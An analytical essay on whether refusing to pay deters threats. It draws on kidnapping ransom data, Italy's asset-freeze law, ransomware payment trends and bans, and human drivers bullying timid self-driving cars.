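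Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that paying encourages kidnapping than that refusing deters it. In September 1969 Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The following June it freed 40 for the German ambassador, and after a kidnapping that December it freed 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay took a hard line in 1970, but kidnappings continued there too, many of them for publicity and with no demand. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means. A government that adopts a tough negotiating policy may also hunt kidnappers harder, so we can't tell from a fall in kidnappings which of the two worked.

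### Kidnappers who want something else

In Lapan and Sandler's model, a pledge to refuse fails if terrorists gain from a kidnapping even without concessions. Jenkins gives many examples of such gains. Hostages bring publicity, embarrass governments, drive away foreign investors and protect a group from air strikes. Some kidnappers want a concession from the local government rather than from Washington. In 118 of the 356 American cases the kidnappers are unknown, and Jenkins thinks they were mostly criminal gangs after cash. Such gangs don't care whether the money comes from a government or a family, and American policy has never prevented families and employers from paying.

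Argentina's government refused to deal with kidnappers in the early 1970s, so the guerrillas turned to companies. They first demanded food for the poor and later cash, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about thirty bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's could get that much or more from a single kidnapping. The government's refusal may have protected officials, but executives became the targets, so the policy would look successful if only kidnapped officials were counted.

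Refusing to pay also can't influence who is taken if kidnappers don't choose their victims. In war zones, gangs often seize any foreigner they come across and sell him to a terrorist group. In a 2015 study of jihadist kidnappings for the US Military Academy at West Point, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded that a hostage's nationality affects what happens to him afterwards but not whether he is taken. In terms of the break-even condition, countries that refuse are then threatened as often as countries that pay, so refusing only harms their citizens.

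Jenkins suggests that a group holding captives of several nationalities may kill some to frighten the other governments into paying. The blackmailer with the private letters loses $5,000 by publishing them, but a group like the Islamic State may gain by killing an American if this raises the ransom it can get for a European. The group gives up the least ransom by killing hostages whose government refuses to pay.

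### Fewer hostages or more deaths?

Even if refusing to pay deters some kidnappings, it may be worse for those who are still kidnapped. According to New America, 81% of non-British EU hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity.

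The pattern is similar across all the groups New America studied. Kidnappers murdered 41 of the 225 Americans (18%), 14 of the 137 Britons (10%) and 35 of the 823 other Westerners (about 4%).

Refusal probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Jihadist groups were fighting American and British forces for most of this period and had other reasons to kill those countries' citizens. Loertscher and Milton's figures, which Jenkins reports, offer a partial check: jihadist groups killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6%. The British government had the same policy in both cases, but some of the other kidnappers were after cash that private parties supplied.

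France's experience suggests otherwise. Jihadist groups regard it as an enemy too, but they released most of its citizens while it was paying. In 2010, after a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, France resolved to pay less often and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that attempt. But several of the twelve died during rescues or in reprisal for them, so their deaths are evidence about the effects of raids as much as the effects of refusing to pay. France also continued to pay in some cases.

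One can put the two effects together in a rough calculation. Take the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, so that a country that pays suffers 187 kidnappings for every 100 it would suffer if it refused. Suppose also that jihadist groups carry out all of them, and that New America's release rates result entirely from the policy:

- paying: 187 kidnappings, of which 19% don't end in freedom, or about 36 people
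- refusing: 100 kidnappings, of which 75% don't end in freedom, or 75 people

On these assumptions, refusing to pay would have to prevent almost three quarters of kidnappings to do better for the hostages, well above any estimate by Brandt and colleagues. But refusing could do better if hostility towards America explains most of the difference in release rates. It does better if the policy itself raises the share of hostages who aren't freed from 19% to less than about 36%.

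The calculation leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins proposes converting each ransom into the number of AK-47s it would buy, and thinks that denying terrorists funds is a good reason to refuse even if refusal deters nobody. New America replies that kidnapping Westerners was only a minor source of income for the Islamic State, and that governments can cut off its funds without getting hostages killed. Both arguments are about funding rather than deterrence, but a government that refuses to pay in order to protect people who might die in the next bombing can reasonably accept a worse result for its hostages.

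### The people who bear the cost

In the decision theorists' examples, the victim who refuses also benefits from being known to refuse. When a government sets the policy, the benefits go to travellers who never find out that a kidnapper passed them over, while the harm falls on a few hostages and their families. Diane Foley's son James, a journalist, was a hostage of the Islamic State for almost two years before it killed him. According to PBS, she told a panel that officials had repeatedly assured her that "this policy keeps us safe".

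A traveller might still agree to the policy before leaving home, if it made her more likely to return. Whether it does depends on figures as uncertain as those above. War reporters and aid workers also face far more danger than most citizens, so a policy that is good for the average citizen could be bad for them. And an official who refuses has less at stake than the blackmail victim whose own letters will be published, so his refusal is easier to believe but also more likely to be a mistake.

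As a compromise, the US government refuses to pay ransoms but lets families pay them. Officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could be prosecuted for paying, but in 2015 President Obama announced that the government would not prosecute. Jenkins says this had always been the policy. The compromise spares families the worst effects of the government's refusal, but an American hostage may still be worth money to kidnappers.

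### Italy freezes the family's assets

Italy tried to close this gap with a law of March 1991 that made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and his close family. Magistrates had previously done this at their own discretion. According to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*, the law also made it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers. The newspaper cited official figures of 631 people kidnapped from 1969 to 1991 and 38 from then until the late 1990s. That is a fall from almost 30 a year to about six.

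But most of the fall in kidnappings came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count an average of 46 ransom kidnappings a year in Italy from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year from 1985 to 1994. They consider the law a weak explanation for why the kidnappings ended. By 1991 the drugs trade offered better returns at less risk. The police had become better at tracing kidnappers, prison terms had become harsher, and armed officers had killed four men at Luino before they could carry out a kidnapping.

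Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransom payments continued despite the law, and that the state itself had used secret funds to pay informers and intermediaries. There was more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, perhaps because such funds had become harder to hide. A kidnapper who knew this would have had little reason to treat the law as a real commitment.

One of their cases also shows why paying is sometimes a poor bargain. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in January 1988, and his family paid a billion lire that August. The kidnappers called it a first instalment and later asked for as much as five billion more. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, three years before the law required it. Casella spent 743 days in captivity before escaping on his own.

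The freeze may have changed how long kidnappings lasted. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. Their simplest model showed no significant effect. When they accounted for the decades-long trend towards longer kidnappings, they found that, at any given point, captivity was ending at about three times the rate under the law. After 1991, kidnappers seemed either to settle within a few days, before the authorities could act, or to hold their victims for around 200 days, possibly because families needed longer to borrow money secretly.

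This pattern is based on fewer than twenty cases after the law. Detotto and colleagues also report a rise in very short kidnappings, but their figure is too close to zero to support much. They left out the 28 kidnappings in which the victim died, and they say they can't determine how the law affected anyone's decision to kidnap, which is the effect that matters most for the argument about threats.

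Harsher punishment, the other main change, may have made kidnappings more deadly. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that deaths became more common in Italian kidnappings after the state raised the penalty for kidnapping, and less common after it raised the penalty for murder. If a kidnapper already faces a very long sentence, killing the only witness adds little to it. But Barbieri and Mete found no marked trend in the death rate in their data, apart from a brief rise in 1989.

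### Ransomware victims increasingly refuse

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt or steal its files and demand money. They send far more demands than kidnappers do, which should make the effects of refusal easier to measure. The most widely quoted figures come from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond and publishes the share of its clients who pay.

The ransom payment rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, and 19% when attackers stole data without encrypting anything, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) describes a six-year decline, with a rate of 28% in early 2024. The rate fell to another record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

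Coveware's clients aren't a random sample. They have hired specialists, who may talk them out of paying, and companies that pay quietly on the first day never appear in the figures. Still, changes in who its clients were probably don't fully explain a six-year decline in its records.

It isn't clear that these victims are following a policy of refusal. Paganini writes that large firms refuse because they have realised paying rarely prevents a leak. If paying doesn't prevent the harm, a victim who cares only about the consequences of this one decision should refuse too, whatever her decision theory. The record shows that many victims now expect little from paying, but it is almost no evidence of how many would accept a loss to deter the next attack.

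Attacks can still be profitable when few victims pay. A gang that can't tell which victims will pay is in much the same position as a blackmailer facing one victim who randomises. Coveware put the average payment in the third quarter of 2025 at $376,941. If 23% of victims pay that much, a gang collects an average of about $87,000 per victim attacked. By the formula for randomised refusal, it loses money only if each refused attack costs it more than about $113,000. The average payment is volatile, and had fallen by 66% from the previous quarter, but the example shows how a small minority of payers can keep it profitable to attack everyone.

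Counts of attacks are also biased. Gangs often publish the names of victims who haven't paid, and analysts use these lists to track the number of attacks. If fewer victims pay, the lists get longer even when the number of attacks stays the same. Someone who relied on them could wrongly conclude that refusing to pay provokes attacks.

One firm's refusal can protect it only if attackers choose their targets. Coveware reports that until recently 99% of the market was "purely opportunistic", meaning that gangs attacked whichever networks they could get into. In 2025 more of them began to select victims. Silent Ransom concentrates on insurers and law firms, and in 2026 attackers posing as IT staff walked into law offices and copied files from the computers. Gangs that take this much trouble have more reason to find out whether a target is likely to pay, so a reputation for refusing should protect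 a firm more than it used to.

Refusing can also be expensive. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, put the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. That was 11% more than a year earlier. Victims who pay also have to clean up their systems, so refusing accounts for only part of this cost.

North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws that forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransoms. In July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering the public sector and operators of critical infrastructure. A legal ban is more credible than a declaration, and an attacker can easily see that a network belongs to a county in Florida, so these laws test refusal more fairly than one company's private resolve does. A study would need to compare attacks on public bodies before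 and after a ban with attacks on similar bodies elsewhere, and check whether attacks on nearby private firms had increased, as they did on companies in Argentina. If a gang attacks a county despite the ban, the county's residents go without services because of a rule they didn't choose.

### Cars that always give way

Drivers can exploit self-driving cars without sending a demand. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, cite reports from 2016 and 2020 that human drivers bully timid autonomous cars. A driver who knows that such a car always brakes can cut in front of it at little risk. This evidence is weaker than the kidnapping data, since the paper cites the reports only to motivate its mathematics. But the mechanism is simple, because all cars of one model behave alike and a driver who has met a few can predict the rest.

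Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary experiment would miss the problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each morning between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The careful days bring fewer accidents and only modestly longer journeys, so the company makes every car careful. Drivers then learn what to expect, and journeys become much slower. The experiment missed this slowdown because it measured only the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known for it.

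A car that learns from its own rewards can make the same mistake. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box earns an average of 10*p*, and taking both earns an average of 10*p* + 5. An agent that always takes one box therefore gets 10, while one that always takes both gets 5. But whatever its current policy, the agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more on average. If it keeps trying both options and settles on a policy, it will settle on taking both. Bell and colleagues compare this choice to letting other drivers cut in.

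None of this makes it wise for a car to stop giving way. A driver who misjudges a stubborn car may cause a crash, and the stubborn car's passengers had no more say in its policy than hostages have in their government's. To find out whether a slightly firmer style is worth the risk, a company would have to use different styles in different cities and keep each in place long enough for local drivers to notice.
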